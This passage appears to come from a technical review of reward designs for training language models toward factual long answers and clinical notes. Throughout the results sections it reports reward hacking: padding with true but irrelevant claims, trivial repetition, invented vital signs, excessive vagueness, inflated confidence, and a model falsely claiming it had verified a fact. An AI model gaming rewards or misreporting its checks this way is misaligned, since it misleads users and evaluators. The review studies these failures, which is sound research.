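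An empty answer would always earn the full reward, so the reward alone cannot keep answers informative. That depends on a second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model wrote short answers with little information. In the later test by Amatya and colleagues, some trained models cut their answers to a single word.

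With a stronger penalty, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Correct claims made up about 1% of the net loss, and claims that unlikely to be true are worth deleting under practically any objective, including F1. So the experiment shows that the model could recognise many of its worst guesses, but not that an all-or-nothing reward handles borderline claims well.

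About five claims per biography were still wrong after training. One reason may be that the reward penalises only contradictions. An invented detail about an obscure person goes unpenalised if none of the eight passages mentions the subject, so the reward is more lenient in practice than the all-or-nothing rule in the derivation.

The model also learned to decline short questions. When allowed to answer "I don't know", it did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about lesser-known people and things. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6%, compared with 20.2%), so training had not erased the model's knowledge.

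These gains did not carry over well to another group's test. Chen and colleagues had raised the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. *Only Say What You Know* includes Binary RAR as a baseline, trained on different prompts and scored with VeriScore, and there the same model's precision fell from 30.68% to 29.64%. The training data, the evidence and the verifier all differed, so which of them mattered is hard to tell. Researchers may also put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own. But the original result depends on more than the form of the reward.

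### Judging reliability before answering

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) proposes calibration-aware generation, which separates what a model considers from what it finally states. The model reasons as usual but labels each step as reliable or unreliable, then writes its answer from the reliable steps.

To produce training examples, VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's original answer, softening or omitting anything that rests on an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.79% to 79.80%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new. The model trains on these examples, and a smaller model can then be trained further on a larger model's predictions (distillation).

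The table gives the averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of prompts, with recall estimated from a fixed K.

| Training | Precision | Estimated recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.24 | 79.44 | 65.63 |
| Refusing uncertain questions | 32.47 | 32.14 | 30.24 |
| Binary RAR | 62.68 | 76.22 | 65.76 |
| Calibration-aware | 70.84 | 73.08 | 69.11 |
| Calibration-aware, with distillation | 69.70 | 76.76 | 70.63 |

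Refusing whole questions scored poorly on all three measures, including precision, presumably because a refusal scores zero on each. Calibration-aware training raised precision by about ten points but lowered recall by six, and distillation recovered about half of the lost recall.

The recall figures probably understate how much true content the answers lost, because an answer with well over K supported claims can lose many true ones without lowering its estimated recall. Final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, depending on the model, though some of the missing text was surely padding or error.

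The training worked best when a step needed 40% to 50% of its claims supported to count as reliable, and a threshold of 60% made the F1@K scores worse. With F1 at about 0.7, the earlier derivation puts the best threshold at around 0.35, fairly close to that range. But with a threshold below 50%, a step can be labeled "reliable" even when most of its claims lack support. The label means that including the step tends to improve F1, which is probably less than a reader would expect "reliable" to mean.

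The labels influence what the model writes. Answers became longer when the experimenters randomly switched labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) present CURE, a system that has the model list its claims and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1, instead of labelling each step. An unverified date in a biography, for example, might get 0.3. The system can drop claims below a chosen confidence, and it hedges the claims it keeps by printing the number beside each one.

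In the final stage of training, the reward for an answer is the sum of (z − 0.6) over its claims, where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds 0.6. Unlike F1, this reward never encourages including a claim that is more likely false than true, and its threshold does not depend on the quality of the rest of the answer. When Liu and Wang raised the deduction from 0.6 to 1.0, a correct claim earned nothing, and the model became overcautious and covered fewer facts. A false claim receives the same deduction whatever confidence the model gave it, so hedging does not reduce the penalty during training.

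Liu and Wang first tried rewarding correct claims and accurate confidence together. As the claims improved, the model could get most of the reward by always reporting high confidence, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They therefore train confidence separately, using pairs of outputs that make the same claims with different confidence.

With Llama 3.1 8B, precision rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Part of this gain may arise because CURE's own list of claims goes straight to the verifier, while VeriScore had to extract the other systems' claims from prose, which introduces errors. The paper measures recall against the reference facts in FactRBench, which is a better test than a fixed K. CURE did better than the original model on accuracy and recall combined at every reasonable setting.

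CURE's confidence scores are not very informative yet. Given a random true claim and a random false one, CURE assigns the true one higher confidence about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. On biographies, word probabilities from the untrained model did slightly better. A reader who sees 0.9 beside one claim and 0.6 beside another has some reason to prefer the first, but should not take either number literally.

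### Less specific claims

Deleting a claim removes its correct parts along with the wrong detail. The theory behind conformal factuality allows any sequence of increasingly vague answers, not only those made by deleting claims. Mohri and Hashimoto chose deletion because it is simple to implement.

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a vaguer alternative to each claim, and a scorer rates how well the evidence supports each version. The system keeps the precise version if its rating passes a threshold, uses the vaguer one if only that passes its own threshold, and otherwise drops the claim. In their example, the evidence confirms that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not the year given in the draft, so the system keeps the place and drops the year. They use labelled examples to set both thresholds, with some statistical caution,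 so that fewer than 10% of the claims in the output are unsupported.

GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts and contained 11,705 claims. In the table, "detail kept" counts a precise claim as 1, a vague one as 0.6 and a deleted one as 0, whether or not the claim is supported.

| Method | Claims left | Precision | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 |
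| Keeping or refusing whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 |
| Vaguer claims, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 0.993 | 0.863 |
| Vaguer claims, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 |
| Vaguer claims, perfect judgement | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 |

Handling claims individually is clearly better than refusing whole answers. Making doubtful claims vaguer has a much smaller advantage over deleting them. Judging from the figures, the calibrated system kept almost exactly as many precise claims as deletion did and added about 260 vague ones (roughly 2% of the draft), most of them supported.

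Better judgement of what the evidence supports would not help much more. Of the draft's roughly 900 unsupported claims, only about 250 had a vaguer version that was supported, so even a system with perfect judgement would have to delete the other 650. Vaguer wording might matter more with a weaker model, whose drafts would contain more near misses, or if the system tried several levels of vagueness for each claim.

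The row for fixed thresholds shows that a system can pass the check by making claims vague. That version had the highest precision of any usable method, but its scores imply that it blurred about 2,100 claims. Only 900 claims were unsupported, so at least 1,200 of the blurred ones were already supported. In a smaller trial on 140 prompts, the same settings left 721 claims, of which around 690 were vague, and precision was 0.996. Choosing by precision alone would favour this system over the calibrated one, just as it can favour a terse model in the Formula 1 comparison.

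Training can also push a model towards vague claims, even if nobody offers it a vaguer alternative. When Chen and colleagues used VeriScore as the reward in place of Binary RAR, the model drifted towards general statements that were trivially true. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how helpful an answer is, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas the model trained with Binary RAR scored 53.9. A second fact-checker can catch false claims that the first one missed, but it would probably have passed these statements too, because they were accurate.

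Huang and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend reporting the amount of supported detail alongside precision. This helps, but the amount depends on their assumption that every vague claim is worth 0.6 of a precise one. In the invented example of the Harrow Bridge, the draft gave 1948 as the end of the trams and the archive gave 1952. "It carried trams until the middle of the century" and "It once carried trams" are both true and would both count as 0.6, although the first is still useful to most readers and the second is much less informative.

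*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tries to measure the loss directly, using information theory instead of a fixed weight. In the simplest version of such a measure, replacing a year with its decade loses about 3.3 bits, because the decade contains ten possible years and log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Replacing it with its century loses about 6.6 bits. The paper's method, Selective Abstraction, also replaces uncertain claims with less specific ones that the model is more confident about. A further procedure picks the confidence threshold needed to meet a chosen error rate with high probability. Across five models and two benchmarks, Selective Abstraction gave a better balance between errors and retained content than seven other methods.

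Counting bits distinguishes a slightly vague claim from an empty one, which a fixed weight cannot do, but the count does not depend on the question. The phrase "until the middle of the century" has the same number of bits whether the reader wants to know what kind of traffic used the bridge or when the last tram ran, although it loses nothing that matters for the first question and leaves out most of the answer to the second.

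## Training on claim precision and recall together: clinical notes

A doctor's note on a consultation mostly reports one conversation, so a single transcript can help show whether the note is accurate and complete. In October 2025, Jhaveri and colleagues at Oracle Health AI used this to train a model by reinforcement learning without any human-written notes. Both precision and recall rose, whereas Santillana did not report a gain in both for the Formula 1 loop.

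### From conversation to reward

The notes have four parts, known as SOAP: the patient's own account (subjective), findings from examinations and tests (objective), the doctor's assessment, and the plan. Before training, GPT-4o extracts the claims from each conversation, and the program stores them as a fixed list. During training, the policy (Llama 3.1 8B) writes three notes about one conversation, and GPT-4o extracts the claims from each note. The program then computes recall, the share of the stored claims that the note implies, and precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation implies.

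The reward is F1 multiplied by ten, and GRPO compares each note's reward with the average of the three. The table shows an invented group.

| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 7.0 | +0.5 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.0 | +1.5 | 8.0 | +3.0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 0 | −5.0 |

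Without gating, the average reward is 6.5. Note C has the highest precision, but it omits so much that training makes it less likely. Note B has the lowest precision, and training increases its likelihood the most.

The last two columns show the effect of an optional rule called reward gating, which sets the reward to zero if F1 is below 0.6. In a mixed group like this one, gating makes the push away from note C two and a half times as strong, although Jhaveri and colleagues describe it as a way to suppress updates from poor notes. It also separates the two passing notes less, since B's advantage is now one and a half times A's instead of three times. The rule changes nothing if all three notes pass. If all three fall below 0.6, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

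The paper is inconsistent about how the program calculates precision. Its formula checks a note's claims against the conversation, but its outline of the training algorithm checks them against GPT-4o's stored list. If the code follows the outline, a correct detail missing from that list counts as an error.

### A gain in both precision and recall

Jhaveri and colleagues trained the model on 800 conversations and tested it on 200 more from the same collection. They also tested it on ACI-Bench, a separate set of doctor–patient conversations not used in training.

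| Training | Same collection: precision | Recall | F1 | ACI-Bench: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| GRPO, three epochs | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| GRPO with gating, two epochs | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

By this evaluator's count, the trained model's notes include more of what came up in the conversation, and a smaller share of their claims is unsupported. Deleting doubtful claims can't explain the rise in recall, and adding guesses would probably have lowered precision. The notes still miss about three in ten of the listed claims. The paper reports no margins of error or repeated runs, so small differences, such as those between the two trained models, may be due to chance.

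Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that gating speeds up training, because the gated model needed two epochs (passes through the training data) instead of three. But they don't report how the ungated model scored after two epochs, and it may have done just as well by then. Gating also enlarges the advantages in mixed groups, as in the example, so a higher learning rate might have had much the same effect.

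### The judge that knew which note was which

The evaluator that supplied the reward also produced every number in that table. The model's instructions even state that its goal is to maximise the evaluator's F1 score, which measures how well the note covers a list of required facts. The untrained model received the same instructions, so the comparison is fair, but they encourage a model to write for the evaluator. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), which describes a competition entry, has the same weakness more plainly, because its reward, an F1 score for medical concepts, is also the competition's official measure.

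Jhaveri and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare the trained and untrained models' notes on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and unsupported statements in them. The researchers report a higher preference for factuality too in the abstract, but in the results section they report that GPT-5 preferred the two about equally on factuality. A tie would not be surprising, since precision rose by 2.2 points, or about one more supported claim in every 45.

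A bigger problem is that the published prompt labels the notes "Base" and "GRPO", which identifies the trained model's note to GPT-5. The prompt also tells GPT-5 to pay special attention to whether each note captures every atomic clinical fact, which is close to what the reward measures. A blind comparison with the notes in shuffled order would have been just as easy to run. No clinician judged the notes, although the paper calls the result "expert-level evaluation".

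### What belongs in a note

Jhaveri and colleagues based their reward on DocLens (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation method that extracts its list of claims from a note written by a person. Its precision is the share of a machine-written note's claims that the human note implies. This assumes that the human note contains only important information, so a true but trivial remark lowers the score. Jhaveri and colleagues replaced the human note with the conversation, which removed both the need for a reference answer and the penalty for trivia. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that DocLens agreed with medical experts much better than older measures did, but that finding may not apply to the modified version.

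A note that copied out the whole conversation would score close to ten under the new reward. The trained model evidently did little of this copying, since GPT-5 preferred its notes for brevity, but the paper doesn't report their length.

A Thai study, *ASCRIBE*, gives a better idea of how much of a consultation a note should leave out. Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) worked with physicians to define six levels of importance for facts from a consultation. The top three cover facts that affect the diagnosis, facts that affect the treatment, and facts that medical standards require, such as drug allergies. The lowest, "irrelevant", includes repeated statements, administrative details and the doctor's explanations to the patient.

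They also had a physician check their machine-made lists, which was not done for the Oracle lists. In 23 consultations, Gemini 2.5 Pro fully captured 92.3% of the 571 facts on the physician's lists. Of the 651 facts that Gemini listed, 10.6% had no counterpart on the physician's lists. These extra facts may be true, but a completeness reward based on such a list encourages a model to include them.

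As a baseline, Kalavantavanich and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, with the two rewards from the Oracle work, for completeness and factual grounding. They then added rewards for extracting the right facts and labelling their importance before writing the note. The table gives results on 50 Thai consultations. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with notes that physicians wrote.

| Prompt and training | Precision | Recall, all facts | Recall, top three levels | ROUGE-L |
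|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, untrained | 84.7 | 38.4 | 46.6 | 0.318 |
| Standard prompt, two rewards | 83.5 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 0.229 |
| ASCRIBE prompt, untrained | 87.0 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 0.303 |
| ASCRIBE prompt, all rewards | 87.1 | 62.1 | 71.2 | 0.277 |

With the two original rewards, recall rose by 23 points and precision fell by about one. On a second set of 44 consultations from another clinic, recall rose by 21 points and precision again fell by about one. The joint gain did not recur, though adding so much content with so little loss of precision is arguably more useful than what the Oracle model achieved. The setups differ in language, model and judge, and Gemma started with much lower recall, so it had more to gain. With the full set of ASCRIBE rewards, both measures did rise on the second set of consultations, precision from 87.0 to 89.4 and recall from 46.6 to 64.0.

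Recall of important facts rose by almost the same amount as recall of all facts, so the model did not learn to prioritise them from the two original rewards. This is expected when a reward weights every fact equally. Even the ASCRIBE completeness reward seems to count facts labelled irrelevant, because its definition covers the whole list.

The fall in ROUGE-L is harder to interpret. Kalavantavanich and colleagues take it as a sign that word overlap is a poor measure of clinical quality, and the drop in recall to 33.9 after training directly on ROUGE-L supports this view. But the trained notes may also have overlapped less because they included details that physicians chose to leave out. Asking physicians would settle the question. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet done so, and that their main measures also serve as training rewards.

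A conversation can also contain too little to support the whole note. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that a discharge summary combines evidence from the record with clinical inference and planning that the record may not support. The same can happen in the assessment section of a SOAP note. If a doctor suspects a condition but doesn't mention it to the patient, a note that includes the suspicion loses precision.

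### Cleaner conversations than a clinic's

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that their gains are probably a lower bound, because the test conversations were clean and the untrained model was already good. Their training conversations seem to have been synthetic. They cite *NoteChat*, a collection of dialogues that language models wrote from clinical notes. Omi Health also publishes a dataset with the same name as their training set and describes its data as synthetic.

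The Thai results suggest that noisy conversations could shrink the gains instead. When Kalavantavanich and colleagues replaced human transcripts with speech recognition output, precision for models trained on the two original rewards fell from 87–88% to 65–70%. Models trained with GRPO generally lost more than the large commercial models. This test is closer to actual use, because a real scribe works from speech recognition.

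### Three invented vital signs

Rewarding completeness alone is riskier. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write notes for ACI-Bench conversations, rewarding it only for completeness as judged by another model. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even if nobody had mentioned them in the consultation. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, but invented vital signs were rare in those notes, so the revision didn't fix the fault. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after, and quality, as rated by a stronger model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

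When the eight notes came instead from a sample designed to include outputs that training would favour, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly, to 0.658. Here too, a model rated the quality, because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

Adding precision to the reward penalizes invented claims, but only slightly. Suppose a conversation has 40 listed facts, and a note makes 30 claims, 28 of them supported and each covering a different listed fact. Its F1 is 56/70, or 0.80. Adding three invented vital signs, including a blood pressure reading, lowers F1 to 56/73, or 0.77. If the note also adds two supported claims that each cover another listed fact, F1 returns to 0.80 (60/75). The two versions get the same reward, even if the two added facts are small talk and a doctor might act on the invented blood pressure.

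### A study with clinicians

The best evidence from clinicians comes from a related task, explaining medical reports to patients. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARL*, trained models at Baidu to do this for patients who upload images of the reports and ask questions about them. One part of the reward resembles F1@K. A claim counts only if it is both supported and relevant to the case, so filler claims get no credit. A model sets K separately for each case.

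Another part uses a checklist for each case, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts and clinicians correct. Essential items have a weight of 4 or 5 and optional ones 1 or 2, while faults such as ignoring the patient's main worry lower the score. The weights address a weakness of F1, which counts every fact equally, but clinicians had to review the checklists for the training cases.

Training raised precision and recall for all four models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, precision went from 93.46% to 96.62%, and recall, here the share of checklist items satisfied, went from 60.68% to 72.18%. The high starting precision partly reflects a lenient verifier, which can accept a claim without direct evidence if the claim fits medical consensus. Without the checklist, the claim reward combined with a reward for following a set format raised recall only to 62.81%. The claim reward includes a coverage term, but counting relevant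 claims evidently doesn't ensure that an answer contains the important ones.

Three clinicians then compared answers to 250 held-out cases without knowing which model had written them, and a majority vote decided each case. They preferred G-CARL to a model trained on example answers and to one trained on a judge's overall score. The paper reports results of 136 to 85 and 106 to 64, but doesn't make clear whether these refer to the two rival models or to two aspects of quality. In both, G-CARL won about 62% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is more than chance would explain. Fifty people without medical training also found its answers easier to understand.

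The clinicians' preference is much stronger support than GPT-5's comparison of labelled notes, but it concerns explanations for patients, not notes for doctors. The clinicians also didn't compare versions with one reward removed, so their preference supports the whole method, including the checklists that clinicians helped write, and can't show how much the claim reward contributed.

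## Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance in open-domain answers

An answer to a general question, such as how barriers keep salt water out of coastal aquifers, has no source text limiting what it can include, as a transcript does for a clinical note. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on such questions without a list of facts or an estimate of recall. Their reward combines an answer's accuracy, its level of detail, and whether a judge model prefers it to an answer from the untrained model. They released the paper in August 2025 and presented a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The paper reports gains in both accuracy and detail, but its experiments with parts of the reward removed are more informative because they show a model learning to write true statements that don't answer the question.

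The project began with the observation that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can make more unsupported claims than similar models that don't. On six sets of factual questions, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B trailed Qwen 2.5 32B by 13 points. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Long factual answers are harder for software to check, and a judge model that relies on its own memory also makes factual errors.

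### The three parts of the reward

The model writes its reasoning first and then its answer, and the verifier checks only the answer. If the answer makes T claims and F of them are supported, the reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where W is 1 if the judge prefers the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The extra 1 also penalises very short answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 on this term, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that the reward is therefore higher for more detailed answers at equal precision, even when λ is zero. The second term rewards detail directly, but the logarithm makes each new supported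 claim worth less than the one before.

For the third term, the untrained model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the one being scored is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, since the verifier already checks them.

In an invented example, a question about the history of the Harrow Bridge gets three answers. The terse answer makes one correct claim. The off-topic answer makes 60 claims about bridges in general, 50 of them supported. The detailed answer makes 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and is the only one that wins the judge's comparison.

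| Weights | Terse | Detailed | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.21 |

Without the relevance term, the off-topic answer gets the highest reward. A win adds only 0.1, so the detailed answer leads narrowly in the third and fourth rows and falls behind again when detail is weighted heavily. If the verifier judged 55 of the 60 off-topic claims to be supported instead of 50, the off-topic answer would rank first in every row.

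When λ is 0, adding another claim to the detailed answer raises its expected reward if the claim is more than 73% likely to be true. When λ is 0.1, this threshold falls to 65%. A general statement about bridges is more likely to clear either threshold than a date or a name, so the reward encourages a model to generalise when it has few safe claims left to add.

### Checking thousands of answers during training

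Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers to each, so the verifier had to score roughly 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking them one after another would take about 22 days.

Their version takes less than five seconds per answer, which cuts the total to about 22 hours. It extracts claims from all the sentences at once, sends search queries without waiting for earlier ones to return, and verifies the claims together. The amount of work per answer is much the same, but it runs in parallel on a lot of hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, running on 32 H100 GPUs, handled extraction and verification.

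VeriFastScore needs fewer searches and model calls than VeriScore. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and then makes a single model call. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times as fast overall, although the average times in their paper, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of 4.5.

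VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, which is good enough for ranking models but may not be for a reward. VeriFastScore missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and labeled another 18% differently. Disagreements of that size could change which of four similar answers gets the highest reward. Rajendhran and colleagues themselves consider VeriFastScore too slow for feedback during reinforcement learning.

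### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of training, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In supervised training, the model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. The second kind added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The answers in each pair differed as much as possible in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length limit the model would learn to write less. The third kind also began with supervised training, then applied GRPO with the new reward. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

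| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims, and the judge did not rate its answers as worse. (The untrained model's results on the six benchmarks average 24.1 supported claims, which would make the gain 20%, not 23%.) The increase in detail was uneven, and the number of supported claims hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA.

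DPO matched GRPO on precision, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers to DPO's in most comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to both their reward and online training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. The table can't separate the two effects because the DPO pairs contained no relevance signal. A GRPO model they trained on only the first term of the reward is a better match for DPO, and it had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, online training accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between DPO and the main model, and the relevance term accounts for the other 11.

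The largest gain came on Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen because leading models answer them badly. Precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and supported claims per answer from 7.8 to 20.2. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the trained model lost more comparisons than it won, with a win rate of 47.1%. The model had no search engine and learned from fairly ordinary questions, so it probably didn't acquire many new facts about obscure subjects. Some of the gain may come from making safer, more general claims.

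Other groups have had mixed results with the method. One baseline in *Only Say What You Know* uses a VeriScore reward based on this work, but was trained on different questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0, but for three Qwen3 models it changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 points. Amatya and colleagues, who call the method FactGRPO, used a tenth of the published training and did not reproduce the joint gain in accuracy and detail.

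### True statements that miss the question

In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were "not readily available", and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. By the verifier's count, this answer was accurate and detailed, but a useful answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation.

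The experiments with different weights show how common this became. All the figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
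| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points but lowered the win rate to 43.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward leads to much shorter answers, yet here the number of supported claims increased. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, and the supervised model started from a low 17.5, so there was room to recover.

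Adding a small reward for detail increased the number of claims and raised precision to 74.5%, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The higher precision is surprising because a model that writes more would be expected to make more mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements are less likely to be wrong than specific details, so adding them raises both the number of claims and precision.

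Detecting this exploit requires a measure that considers the question. F1@K does not, so it would rank this model, which has a 36.9% win rate, well above the one chosen as the main result, which has a 54.4% win rate. With K at 40, the averages in the table correspond to an F1@K of roughly 0.84 for this model and 0.70 for the main one.

Compared with training on precision alone, adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Weighting detail heavily then lowered the win rate to 45.7%, even with the relevance term in place, much as in the invented example. Chen and colleagues consider a detail weight of 0 or 0.01 reasonable. Their main model uses 0, so its reward has no separate term for detail, despite the three-part design.

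The paper prints in full one pair of answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The untrained model invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out such details and added that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736. It also wrote that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties and "is equipped to handle emergency situations", which would be true of almost any large hospital. The trained model's answer is clearly more accurate, but it contains some filler even with the relevance term. The model also wrote in its reasoning that it had verified the address before, although it had no way to look anything up.

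An older experiment produced a cruder version of the same exploit. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write a short explanation before answering a question. They first tried a fact-checking program as the reward, but it was too slow because each score required a call to a web service, so they used a larger language model to estimate whether the explanation was factually correct.

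When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. Repeating an obvious truth was an easy way to be factual. When Ramnath and colleagues added a reward for varied wording, the model began to write incomplete explanations. For example, when asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to suffer hypothermia, it defined hypothermia but didn't mention the temperature on Venus. They give only a few examples and don't count how often these problems occurred. They also found similar repetition in larger models without this training, so the original reward may have amplified an existing tendency.

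### How separate the evaluation was

Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified claims during training, and the two smaller models supplied with the original VeriScore did so for the final scores. The 8-billion-parameter base model judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. This is a better safeguard than Ewe had, because the trained model can't have succeeded just by learning the quirks of one extractor or one judge.

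The two checkers can still make the same mistakes, because both follow VeriScore's definition of a claim, take their evidence from Google and ignore relevance. The final judge, like the training judge, assesses whether an answer is better than the untrained model's, so the win rate partly measures how well the model does what it was trained to do.

Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing an estimate of $4 per response and calling the cost prohibitive. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800, which seems modest for a project that ran on 72 H100 GPUs. These answers are longer than the biographies on which the estimate was based, so checking them would cost more, but even a small sample would have given some idea of whether the precision figures were right.

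### More claims, less of what matters

A win for relevance also doesn't show what an answer left out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, checked for omissions using a list of required and optional points for each question. Two leading models wrote the lists independently, and a third merged them. The researchers then trained two models on an adapted version of the Meta reward. They kept the detail and relevance terms, each with a weight of 0.1, but replaced precision with an all-or-nothing score for whether every sentence was supported.

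With Qwen3-4B, the number of factual sentences per answer rose from 16.0 to 19.9, while coverage of the checklist of what the question called for fell from 0.459 to 0.418. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both numbers dropped sharply, with coverage falling from 0.364 to 0.223. The all-or-nothing score probably caused most of this decline, since training on it alone reduced coverage to 0.163. The results therefore don't show that the original reward would lower coverage, but the Qwen figures do show that the number of factual sentences can rise while coverage falls.

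Wang and colleagues then replaced the reward's detail term with checklist coverage and reduced the relative weight of the all-or-nothing score. Coverage rose to 0.499 for Qwen and 0.461 for the DeepSeek model, and the share of fully supported answers stayed above its starting level. Both the reward and the evaluation used the same kind of checklist, which favours this version. This version also requires strong models to write a checklist for every training question.

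### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (Li and colleagues at Baidu, September 2025) takes its checklists from the model's own verified claims. The checklists average about 11 facts per question.

During training, a small model compares each new answer with the list. If c listed facts are consistent with the answer, x are contradicted by it and m are missing from it, then

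recall = c / (c + x + m)

checklist precision = c / (c + x)

These formulas ignore any claim that isn't on the list. A third score, truthfulness, covers every claim in the answer. It is the average rating from another model, which estimates whether each claim is true without searching for evidence. The best version of the reward combines them as

factual reward = ¼ recall + ¼ checklist precision + ½ truthfulness

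The full reward adds a small term for general quality, a penalty for the wrong format and a penalty that begins when an answer exceeds 850 tokens.

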